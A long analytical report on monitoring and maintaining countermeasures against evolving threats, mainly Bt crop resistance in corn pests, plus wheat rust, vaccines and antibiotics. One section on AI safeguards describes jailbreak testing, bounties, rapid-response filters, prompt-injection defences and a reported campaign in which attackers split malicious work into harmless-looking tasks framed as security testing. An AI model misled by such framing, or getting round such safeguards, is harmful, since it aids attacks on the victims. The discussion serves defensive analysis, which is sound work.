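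Sweet corn suits this monitoring because late plantings attract many more earworm moths than field corn does. Most ordinary ears contain larvae, so collaborators can examine fewer ears. Growers also harvest sweet corn before it matures, while its toxin level is still high. *Field-Evolved Resistance in Corn Earworm to Cry Proteins* reports that the Bt varieties gave over 95% control in most trials when they were new, which makes later survivors easy to notice.

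The network has run every year since 2017. *Sweet Corn Sentinel Monitoring Network* (Dively, 2025) compares its results with those from older plots in Maryland. Cry1Ab is closely related to Cry1Ac, and the other variety makes two Cry toxins.

| Plots | Survival ratio, Cry1Ab | Survival ratio, Cry1A.105 and Cry2Ab2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland, early years | 0.28 (1996–2003) | 0.19 (2010–2013) |
| Maryland, later years | 0.64 (2004–2016) | 0.41 (2014–2016) |
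| Network, 2017–2019 | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.67 to 0.93 |
| Network, 2020–2022 | 0.95 to 1.07 | 0.89 to 0.95 |
| Network, 2023 | 1.09 | 0.85 |
| Network, 2024 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The Maryland plots show that the loss of control began more than a decade before the network started. Small year-to-year changes mean little, because published figures for the same year can differ. For 2022, *Extended Sentinel Monitoring of Helicoverpa zea Resistance to Cry and Vip3Aa Toxins* (Dively, Kuhar and colleagues, 2023) gives a ratio of 0.82 for the two-toxin variety, while Dively's later summary gives 0.92.

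The ratio can exceed 1 because the toxin reduces cannibalism. Older earworm larvae kill each other until one or two remain in an ordinary ear, but a dose of Cry1Ab too weak to kill them makes them less aggressive, so more of them survive together. Dively takes a ratio of 1 to mean that essentially every larva has some resistance. This may overstate the resistance, because cannibalism lowers the count in the ordinary ears and so raises the ratio. Larvae on Cry1Ab corn still developed more slowly and ate somewhat less, but the toxin had clearly stopped protecting the ears.

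### Why the laboratory tests disagreed

Collecting larvae only from ordinary plants may have hidden some of the resistance, since it leaves out the insects that survive on Bt crops. But it can't be the whole explanation, because diet tests can detect the resistance even in insects from ordinary plants. *Populations of Helicoverpa zea (Boddie) in the Southeastern United States* includes four samples collected from ordinary corn in Louisiana in 2018. Killing half of these insects took 17 to 43 times as much Cry1Ab as killing half of a laboratory strain. *Practical resistance to Cry toxins and efficacy of Vip3Aa* reports 235 diet tests on 95 strains from five southern states. Most strains were resistant to Cry toxins, and higher survival in the laboratory generally went with poorer control in the field.

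The companies' baseline for comparison probably mattered more. They looked for insects outside the known range of susceptibility, and that range can be wide. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested 56 corn borer populations from places with very little Bt corn. The most tolerant population still tolerated 5.8 times as much Cry1Ab as the most susceptible one, and 8.3 times as much Cry1F, another Bt toxin. A population that started in the middle of such a range could become twice as tolerant without looking unusual. The earworm was also never very susceptible to Cry toxins, so normal and resistant insects differed less.

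Testers can use a laboratory strain as a baseline for measuring resistance, but the result can depend on which strain they choose. Yang, Kerns and colleagues (2021), in *Early warning of resistance to Bt toxin Vip3Aa in Helicoverpa zea*, compared earworms from Snook, Texas, with two laboratory strains. The Texas insects were 3.9 times as tolerant of Vip3Aa as one strain and no more tolerant than the other. The LC50 of one laboratory strain was also about nine times as high in 2016 as in 2020, perhaps because batches of toxin differ in strength. Results from different years are therefore comparable only if testers include the same strain each time.

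The sentinel plots avoid most of these problems by measuring survival on the crop itself, next to a control. But someone has to sample them at the right time. In 2024, only 33 of 54 plantings had enough larvae of the right age to give a ratio for either kind of Cry corn.

### The warning about Vip3Aa

Vip3Aa is the last Bt toxin that still controls many American earworm populations. Yang and colleagues tested it on about 42,000 larvae from three laboratory strains and 71 field strains collected in five southern states from 2016 to 2020. They found that the field strains became significantly less susceptible over those years, relative to the least susceptible laboratory strain. Seven of the 16 strains collected in 2019 were significantly resistant, by up to 13-fold, when compared with a more susceptible laboratory strain.

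The 13-fold result depended heavily on which corn the insects came from. They were collected from Vip3Aa corn at Stoneville, Mississippi. Tables in Yang and colleagues show that, in the same year, insects from corn without Vip3Aa at Stoneville were more susceptible than the laboratory strain, and that the two samples differed more than 25-fold in susceptibility. Sampling survivors on the Bt crop therefore reveals resistance sooner, but it can't show how common resistance is, because the crop has already killed the susceptible insects.

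The sentinel plots give a better idea of how common resistance is. In 2020–2022, Dively and colleagues found 82 live larvae in about 20,000 ears of Vip3Aa corn. If resistance is recessive, the allele frequency is the square root of the survival ratio. They estimated this frequency at 0.115 in the Gulf states, where the ratio was 0.0133, and 0.032 farther north. They call these estimates a worst case, because they counted every live larva as resistant and did not check that all the plants contained the toxin.

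Breeding experiments gave much lower estimates. In an F2 screen, researchers mate the offspring of field-caught moths with each other, so that some of the next generation inherit two copies of a rare allele and survive the toxin. Dively and colleagues cite screens that put the frequency at 0.0065 in Texas and 0.0155 across four southern states. If resistance is recessive, a frequency of 0.115 makes about 1 larva in 75 resistant, while 0.0155 makes about 1 in 4,200 resistant. At the lower frequency, testers would need about 12,500 larvae for a 95% chance of finding a resistant one, so an F2 screen is a much more efficient way to look for an allele that rare.

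Resistance has not surged since the warning. In 2023, 12 of 49 plantings had a few young larvae in Vip3Aa ears. The highest ratios came from Illinois, Nebraska, Iowa, Virginia and North Carolina, possibly because moths had flown north after a generation of exposure in the South. The next year, collaborators examined 10,428 ears, and Dively reports live larvae in Vip3Aa ears at only five plantings. Some collaborators also found older larvae, but tests showed that those ears came from plants without Vip3Aa. Similar mix-ups may have inflated the earlier counts. Dively concluded that susceptibility had not changed, but a survey of this size could easily miss an increase from 1 resistant larva in 4,200 to 1 in 1,000.

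### Why DNA tests can look for the wrong gene

DNA tests could find resistance earlier than either method if scientists knew which genes to check. In *Mismatch between lab-generated and field-evolved resistance to transgenic Bt crops* (2024), Andrew Legan and colleagues looked for the genes behind the corn earworm's resistance to Cry1Ac by analysing the genomes of 937 earworms from 17 sites in seven southern states. Resistance in the field was not associated with any of the 20 genes that earlier work on laboratory strains and other moths had implicated.

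Resistant samples tended to have extra copies of a cluster of nine genes for trypsins, enzymes that digest protein in the gut. But some resistant samples lacked the extra copies, and one susceptible sample had them. Other genes must be involved, and nobody yet knows how the trypsin genes contribute.

A monitoring programme that tested only for the 20 known genes could therefore have reported no resistance while the crop was failing. The risk is greatest when scientists learn about resistance from laboratory strains. They usually start these strains from a limited number of insects and apply strong selection, which favours rare mutations with large effects. In the field, many smaller changes can accumulate over years. Testing for known genes works better for some other pests. Pink bollworm has the same kinds of cadherin mutations in the field as in the laboratory. Banerjee and colleagues reported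 in *Scientific Reports* in 2022 that a DNA test for one large deletion in the fall armyworm had found carriers in Florida but not in neighbouring states.

Scanning the whole genome avoids having to guess which gene will change. Pezzini and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024) sequenced wild earworms from Cry1Ab corn and ordinary corn and could detect signs of selection after a single generation of exposure. Such a scan can show that something is changing before anyone knows what the change does, but a test on living insects is still needed to show whether it protects them. Legan's team had both kinds of data because colleagues in Texas froze the insects from their diet tests instead of throwing them away, as laboratories usually do (Lopez, *Not the usual suspects*, 2024).

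### Wheat rust warnings in Ethiopia

Wheat rust is easier to monitor in one respect, because infected plants are visible and the fungus spreads on the wind, so farmers downwind can take warning from a few infected fields. To identify the race of the fungus, laboratories infect a set of wheat lines with known resistance genes and record which ones become diseased. This shows directly which resistance genes the fungus can overcome, even when nobody knows the mutation responsible.

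Identifying a race doesn't always leave time to act. Olivera and colleagues (*Phytopathology*, 2015) first identified the race behind an Ethiopian stem rust epidemic in samples from early October 2013. The epidemic began in November and destroyed nearly the whole crop in fields of Digalu, the country's most widely grown wheat variety. Farmers can't replace a variety mid-season, so even an immediate laboratory result would have left them only fungicide.

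Ethiopia later had a system designed around that response. Surveyors recorded rust in the field and reported it by mobile phone, and a computer model forecast where the wind would carry spores and where the weather would let them infect wheat. Allen-Sader and colleagues reported in *Environmental Research Letters* in 2019 that officials had used these forecasts in the 2017 and 2018 seasons to decide where to send limited stocks of fungicide. Alerts went to about 10,000 agricultural advisers and 275,000 smallholders. This is good evidence that the warnings arrived in time to be used, but it doesn't show how much wheat they saved.

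### Monitoring safeguards on AI models

An AI developer may have no time to act after an attack becomes public, because anyone can copy it the same day. Developers therefore try to find weaknesses before attackers do, or to notice attacks quickly.

| Method | When it can find a weakness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled expert testing | Before release or on set dates | Later versions, and attacks that the testers don't think of |
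| Bug bounty | While the offer is open | Attacks that people prefer to keep, sell or publish |
| Monitoring of use | After someone attacks the live system | Misuse that resembles ordinary work, and models running elsewhere |

Expert testing gives the earliest warning, but each result applies to one version, and a developer may change the safeguards afterwards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. A static test that finds no jailbreaks also can't rule out rare ones, just as a sample of insects with no resistant individuals can't rule out rare resistance. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations against GPT-5.6 Sol, but that result is compatible with up to 0.3% of such combinations being universal jailbreaks, and attackers need only one.

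Bug bounties bring in more people with more varied methods. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released. OpenAI made a similar offer for GPT-5 later that year, but only to approved applicants who signed a non-disclosure agreement. If a bounty produces no reports, outsiders can't tell whether the defence is strong or few capable people tried.

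Only monitoring how a model is used shows what real attackers are doing. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that it had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. It had split the work into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that the work was defensive security testing. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

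The warning came too late for those victims but may have protected others. Attacks can continue for a long time before a developer recognises them. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three rival developers had trained their own models on Claude's answers, which they collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic caught one of these operations while it was still running.

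Developers' own reports can't show how much misuse the developers fail to notice. When attackers download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, the developer can't monitor what they do with it.

### Deciding on a response beforehand

The level of resistance that should trigger action depends on how long the response takes to work. Suppose a response takes two generations to take effect, and growers want no more than 10% of the pests to be resistant by then. If the odds of resistance double in each generation, growers can wait until 2.7% are resistant, which they would probably detect by testing 110 insects. If the odds rise ninefold, they have to act at 0.14%, which they would need to test about 2,200 insects to detect. In that case, a programme that can test only 300 would need a faster response.

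A temporary problem will sometimes set off a sensitive trigger. At a site in Hamden, Connecticut, in 2023, European corn borers infested 18% of plants producing Cry1Ab and 21% of those producing two Cry toxins. A year later, the figures for four Connecticut sites, including two in Hamden, were 1.6% and 3.8%. Dively suspects that the 2023 insects came from resistant populations in Canada. A sensible first response would be cheap and reversible, such as more sampling the next season, with more expensive measures if the resistance persists.

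People also have to be able and willing to carry out the response. Virginia Tech updates its cypermethrin test results during the growing season, so growers can choose another product for their next spray. They can't change Bt seed once it is planted. The main way to protect Vip3Aa is to plant more corn without it. Growers in the southern United States already have to plant at least 20% of their corn without Bt, but they are reluctant to do so, according to *On-farm large plot comparison of Bt and non-Bt corn hybrids* (2025).

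Poor performance often prompts a response before monitoring does. *Industry perspectives on insect resistance monitoring for transgenic insect protected crops* acknowledges that this happens with changes of Bt product and suggests that monitoring programmes may not be sensitive enough. A legal duty to act on a positive test would not have helped with the corn earworm, because the required tests stayed negative. The duty would also have had to cover field damage and results from independent plots, and to name who must act on them. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, can find a jailbreak within hours, but it has no power to make the developer fix it or delay a release.

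## What upkeep keeps protection going, and who pays for it?

When a countermeasure becomes less effective, responding costs money, and whoever pays often gets only part of the benefit. People can replace a countermeasure that has failed, update one that is still in use, or use one less often so that it lasts longer.

### Replacing a failed countermeasure

Agricultural economists use the term maintenance research for work that keeps yields from falling, such as breeding a new wheat variety after rust has overcome the old one. In 1990, Adusei and Norton estimated that it made up about a third of American research on farm production. Sparger, Norton and colleagues (2013), in *Is the share of agricultural maintenance research rising in the United States?*, put the share at about 40%. Both figures rely on scientists' own accounts of their work. A new variety often both resists disease and yields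 more, so separating maintenance from other research is partly a matter of judgement.

The returns on upkeep can be high. Marasas, Smale and Singh estimated in 2004 that breeding spring wheat for leaf rust resistance at CIMMYT, an international research centre in Mexico, had returned $27 for every dollar spent. That figure depends heavily on an estimate of the damage rust would have done without the new varieties, which nobody can observe.

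Replacement is also slow. The American seed industry needs about five years to bring a new breed to market, according to North Carolina State University's *How social science helps keep bugs off corn* (2026). In a 2022 industry survey, the consultancy AgbioInvestor put the average for a new engineered trait at 16.5 years and $115 million. Some of the oilseed rape genes described earlier failed within three years, so breeders who waited for a failure before starting a replacement would leave growers unprotected.

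### Updating a countermeasure in use

To keep influenza vaccine up to date, WHO recommends strains each February for the next northern winter, because manufacturers need about six months to make the vaccine. If the virus changes in the meantime, the vaccine is out of date before anyone receives it.

Before the winter of 2014–15, a new form of the H3N2 virus spread after WHO had chosen the vaccine strains. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the vaccine was 19% effective that season, compared with 60% in 2010–11. An outdated vaccine can still give useful protection. In 2025, another new form of H3N2 spread after the strains had been chosen, but the UK Health Security Agency's early estimates for that autumn put protection against hospital attendance at over 70% in children and 30% to 40% in adults. Those estimates came soon after vaccination, so they don't account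 for waning later in the winter.

Health services and insurers pay for these updates by buying new doses every year, which gives manufacturers a steady income.

Developers can update AI safeguards much faster, by retraining them on newly found attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) took one example of each of several kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write many variations, and trained an input filter on them. The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on jailbreaks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on modified ones. The test was static, so it doesn't show how long attackers would need to find a new attack.

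By December 2025, OpenAI was running a similar process continuously for the agent in its Atlas browser. An automated attacker searched for prompt injections that worked, and OpenAI trained the agent to resist them. The company did not expect to ever solve prompt injection completely.

Such updates can make a safeguard refuse harmless requests or cost more to run. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its first Constitutional Classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to computing costs. For the system it described in January 2026, the figures were 0.05% and about 1%. Much of this improvement came from better filter design, so it doesn't show that retraining on new attacks has no side effects.

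A fast update isn't necessarily sound. For example, the UK AI Security Institute couldn't verify OpenAI's last changes to GPT-5.5. Developers pay for this upkeep, but the victims of a successful attack may be neither the developer nor its customers.

### Using a countermeasure less

Using less of a countermeasure requires no new invention, but someone has to give up some protection now. A farmer who plants a refuge accepts more pest damage this year so that the toxin stays effective longer. *The economics of managing evolution* points out that planting a refuge can be in the farmer's own financial interest, even without a tax or a legal requirement.

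Leaving upkeep to each farmer works best when the pest stays on the farm. Suppose 100 equal-sized farms share one pest population, and planting another Bt field earns its owner $10 this year but costs the farms a total of $30 in lost future control. The owner bears only 30 cents of that cost, so planting the field pays, even though the group loses $20. If every owner reasons this way, the toxin fails sooner and all of them are worse off. The same reasoning applies to a patient who takes an antibiotic just in case.

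### Rootworm corn in the United States

Seed companies introduced corn that makes Bt toxins against rootworm in 2003, and within six years Iowa fields had resistant rootworms. *Too much of a good thing* (Ye, Difonzo and colleagues, 2025) combined field trials by public universities in ten states from 2005 to 2016 with surveys of what seed the farmers planted. According to Iowa State University, the Bt toxins reduced root injury by 92% in 2005 and 80% in 2016, so injury to Bt roots rose from 8% to 20% of the injury to unprotected roots.

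Rootworm larvae eat little except corn roots, so most starve when a farmer follows corn with soybeans. Farmers in Indiana, Michigan and Ohio usually rotate their crops this way, while many further west grow corn year after year. Farmers in the two regions therefore needed very different amounts of Bt corn.

| 2014–2016 | Eastern states | Western states |
|---|---|---|
| Yield lost to rootworm, bushels per acre | 8.5 | 47.5 |
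| Extra cost of rootworm Bt seed, per acre | $25.70 | $24.10 |
| Best share of corn to plant with it | 18% | 45% to over 75% |

About 50% of the corn that farmers planted in the eastern states was Bt corn. Jenkins (2025), in *Overplanted Bt Corn Affects Bottom Line*, reports that in Indiana in 2015 it saved $9 worth of yield per acre, about a third of the extra cost of the seed.

#### Where the $1.6 billion comes from

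Beckwith's *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt* puts growers' lifetime loss from overplanting at $1.6 billion. MSUToday's *Too much of a good thing* (2025) puts it at $1.98 billion, and the loss for a single year at $99 million. The larger total is twenty times the yearly loss, which is the present value of losing $99 million every year at a 5% interest rate. At about 6%, the total would be $1.6 billion, so a different interest rate could explain the gap.

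The yearly figure can be reconstructed. The three eastern states grew just under 12 million acres of corn a year, so cutting the Bt share from 50% to 18% would have moved about 3.8 million acres to cheaper seed. At $25.70 an acre, that would have saved about $97 million. The estimate therefore seems to measure money spent on unnecessary seed rather than the value of the toxin's lost effectiveness, which could be larger or smaller. It also seems to leave out any yield that farmers would have lost by switching. Subtracting Indiana's $9 an acre would reduce the saving to about $63 million, but that deduction is probably too large because farmers would switch first where rootworms did the least damage.

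#### How the best planting rate was calculated

Ye's doctoral dissertation, *Crop Biotechnology* (2022), contains an earlier version of the analysis. It uses a regression on 1,489 observations to relate root injury in each trial plot, scored from 0 to 1, to whether the plot had Bt corn and how much Bt corn farmers in the surrounding district had planted two years before. The regression controls for rainfall, seed treatments and differences between sites.

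Where the district had previously planted no Bt corn, Bt lowered the injury score by 0.43. Where all the district's corn had been Bt, that advantage was 0.27 smaller. Of this reduction, 0.22 came from less injury to ordinary corn, because fewer rootworms survived. The other 0.05 came from more injury to Bt corn, which is a better sign of resistance because Bt corn should also have suffered less as rootworms became scarcer.

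Ye then modelled farmers who choose between the two kinds of seed and looked for a planting rate that would stay stable if everyone chose sensibly. In the first version, farmers count the seed's extra price and the extra injury to their own Bt corn the following year. In the second, they also count the harm to neighbours, which depends on the share of female beetles that fly to other fields. Ye assumed this share was 5% to 25%. The costs below follow from the dissertation's figures for the eastern states.

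| Cost of planting an acre of Bt corn | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra price of the seed | $26.83 |
| Extra injury on the same farm next year | about $15 |
| Extra injury on neighbouring farms next year | about $1 to $5 |

In the model, the harm to neighbours is so small that counting it barely changes the best planting rate, which is 13% to 14% in the eastern states either way. Eastern farmers were planting far more than even their own interests justified, so Ye and colleagues argue for looking beyond the usual explanation that people overuse a shared resource. But the model counts only one future year. If the loss of susceptibility lasts for decades, the harm to both neighbours and the farmers themselves adds up.

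The published study revised some of the dissertation's numbers. The dissertation has farmers in the eastern states planting Bt on 68% of their corn, while the published study has 50%, so the exact size of the excess is uncertain. There is better support for the finding that farmers plant more Bt corn than they need. The trial fields were planted late to attract egg-laying beetles, and Ye calls them a worst case, so they probably exaggerate how much Bt corn farmers need. The real excess would then be larger than estimated.

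#### Why farmers bought it anyway

Seed companies sell traits in bundles, so a farmer who wants a high-yielding hybrid may also have to buy rootworm toxins, caterpillar protection and herbicide tolerance. Christina DiFonzo, an entomologist and co-author of the study, compares these bundles to cable television packages in Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025). Pricing each trait separately would at least show farmers what they were paying for.

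Many farmers also don't know how many rootworms they have. Christian Krupke, who led the study with Ye, told Jenkins that people without this information tend to choose seed that covers every risk. He recommends planting a strip of unprotected corn and digging up some of the roots, which costs little and benefits the farmer who does it.

#### What critics say

The agricultural consultant Charles Benbrook thinks the study is too mild. In *US farmers are planting too much GM Bt maize*, an article for a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, Robinson (2025) quotes his complaint that the study ignores rising toxin levels in Bt corn, denser planting, and pressure from companies to weaken the rules on resistance. Benbrook does not dispute the $1.6 billion. His toxin figures are for kernels, which rootworm larvae don't eat, so they have little bearing on this pest. His point about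 company pressure is more relevant, because a seed company earns money on every bag and so has little reason to recommend that farmers buy fewer.

The data also end in 2016. In 2024, farmers planted Bt hybrids on 86% of American corn acres, according to Michigan State University's *Overuse of Bt Corn Leads to Pest Resistance in U.S. Corn*. That figure includes corn protected only against caterpillars, so it can't show whether farmers still plant too much corn protected against rootworm.

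### Requiring refuges

The US Environmental Protection Agency has required refuges since the early years of Bt corn, but some farmers have not complied. In *Complacency on the Farm* (2009), Jaffe used industry surveys to show that the share of farmers planting a large enough refuge for corn borers had fallen from about 90% to 78% by 2008. Farmers reported their own compliance, so the true share may have been lower.

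In a 2026 paper described by North Carolina State University, Dominic Reisig and Katherine Dentzman blame the whole system, not just farmers. High-yielding corn without Bt is hard to find, seed companies gain little from selling it, and enforcement is weak. The agency has proposed making farmers buy refuge seed together with Bt seed. Reisig considers this an improvement but thinks it still puts too much responsibility on farmers. Farmers could also buy the refuge seed and not plant it. Reisig and Dentzman suggest tracking seed sales, publishing how well non-Bt hybrids perform, and concentrating on a few good ones.

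Seed blends avoid the compliance problem because the company mixes ordinary seed into every bag. Rootworm corn often comes with 5% ordinary seed. But larvae can crawl between plants and swallow a dose too small to kill them, which may favour partly resistant insects. The accidental blend that helped against pink bollworm in China had about 25% ordinary plants, and Aaron Gassmann, another co-author of the rootworm study, recommends raising the share in rootworm corn above 5%.

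Full compliance with refuge requirements might not have kept Bt corn effective against rootworms, because none of its toxins reaches a high dose against them and resistance alleles were already fairly common when the corn went on sale. Carrière and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Crop rotation mitigates impacts of corn rootworm resistance to transgenic Bt corn* that refuges have not been sufficient against this pest.

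Crop rotation did better. Carrière and colleagues counted the fields of single-toxin Bt corn that rootworms had severely damaged in Illinois, Iowa and Minnesota. They found 29 per million acres in 2011–2013, and the damage cost $163 to $227 an acre. The number fell by 92% in 2014–2016, and districts with more rotation had fewer damaged fields. The agency began requiring rotation in response to resistance only in 2016, according to UC ANR, the University of California's agricultural extension service, so the rule can't explain most of the decline. Rotating crops protects a farmer's own farm the next year, so farmers have a stronger incentive to rotate than to plant a refuge. But rotation can fail too. *Assessment of Inheritance and Fitness Costs Associated with Field-Evolved Resistance* notes that some rootworms have evolved resistance to it.

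### Using antibiotics less and paying for new ones

Hospitals try to keep antibiotics effective through stewardship programmes, in which specialists review prescriptions and stop or change unnecessary ones. A Cochrane review by Davey and colleagues (2017) found that these programmes shortened treatment by about two days without increasing deaths. As with rootworm corn in the eastern states, some of the use had not benefited the user, so users lost little by giving it up.

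The effect on resistance is less certain. Baur and colleagues pooled 32 studies in 2017 (*The Lancet Infectious Diseases*) and found that stewardship was associated with 51% less infection and colonisation with multidrug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria, a group that includes *E. coli*. Most of the studies compared one hospital before and after stewardship began, and hygiene might have improved over the same period. Doctors across Finland cut their use of erythromycin and related drugs in the early 1990s, and Seppälä and colleagues reported in 1997 that resistance in the bacterium that causes strep throat had fallen from 16.5% to 8.6% in four years.

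Stewardship reduces the income of antibiotic developers because doctors hold new drugs in reserve. Achaogen went bankrupt in April 2019, less than a year after American regulators approved its antibiotic plazomicin.

England has tried paying for access to antibiotics instead of sales. In 2022, the National Health Service agreed to pay Pfizer and Shionogi up to £10 million a year each for access to one of its antibiotics, regardless of how much hospitals used, for up to ten years. This removes the companies' reason to promote the drugs, while taxpayers cover the cost of keeping them available. Both drugs were already on the market, so it's not yet clear whether such payments lead to new ones. One country's payments are also too small to support a developer by themselves. American legislators have proposed a larger scheme, the PASTEUR Act, several times since 2020.

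### Does effectiveness return when use stops?

By the formula in the first section, if resistance reduces fitness by 20%, the resistant share would fall from 90% to 1% in about 30 generations once people stop using a countermeasure. If resistance reduces fitness by only 1%, the same fall would take nearly 700 generations.

The best-known recovery is that of the malaria drug chloroquine in Malawi. By 1993, it cured fewer than half of patients there, and the government replaced it with sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine. Kublin and colleagues reported in 2003 that the share of parasites with the main resistance mutation had fallen from 85% in 1992 to 13% in 2000. In a trial that Laufer and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006, chloroquine failed in only 1 of 80 children with malaria. Its replacement failed in 71 of 87, because the parasite had been growing resistant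 to it.

In Kublin's figures, the odds of resistance fell by about 37% a year. If the parasite goes through about five rounds of transmission a year, a fitness disadvantage of roughly 9% per round would explain the decline. Later genetic work by Laufer's group found that susceptible parasites had survived in small numbers and multiplied once chloroquine was gone; the mutation had not reversed. A recovery like this can happen only if some susceptible targets remain or arrive from elsewhere.

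British doctors had the opposite experience with sulphonamides, an old class of antibiotic. Prescriptions fell by 97% between 1991 and 1999, but Enne and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2001 that resistance in *E. coli* at a London hospital had risen from 39.7% to 46.0%. In later laboratory tests, one common plasmid with the resistance gene made the bacteria grow slightly better, so carrying it was not a disadvantage that would drive resistance down. The gene also often sits next to genes for resistance to other antibiotics that doctors still prescribed, and their use kept selecting for the whole group.

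Lost susceptibility can return, as Malawi and the pink bollworm in China show. In rootworms, though, DiFonzo calls the loss "irreversible", and Krupke says much the same. They are probably right for any period that matters to a farmer. Laboratory studies have mostly found that resistance has small fitness costs or none, and rootworms have only one generation a year, so 700 generations would take seven centuries. Companies also keep putting the old toxins into new hybrids, so selection for resistance continues. Susceptibility is easier to keep than to restore, and some remains in the eastern states, where resistance is less widespread than in the west.
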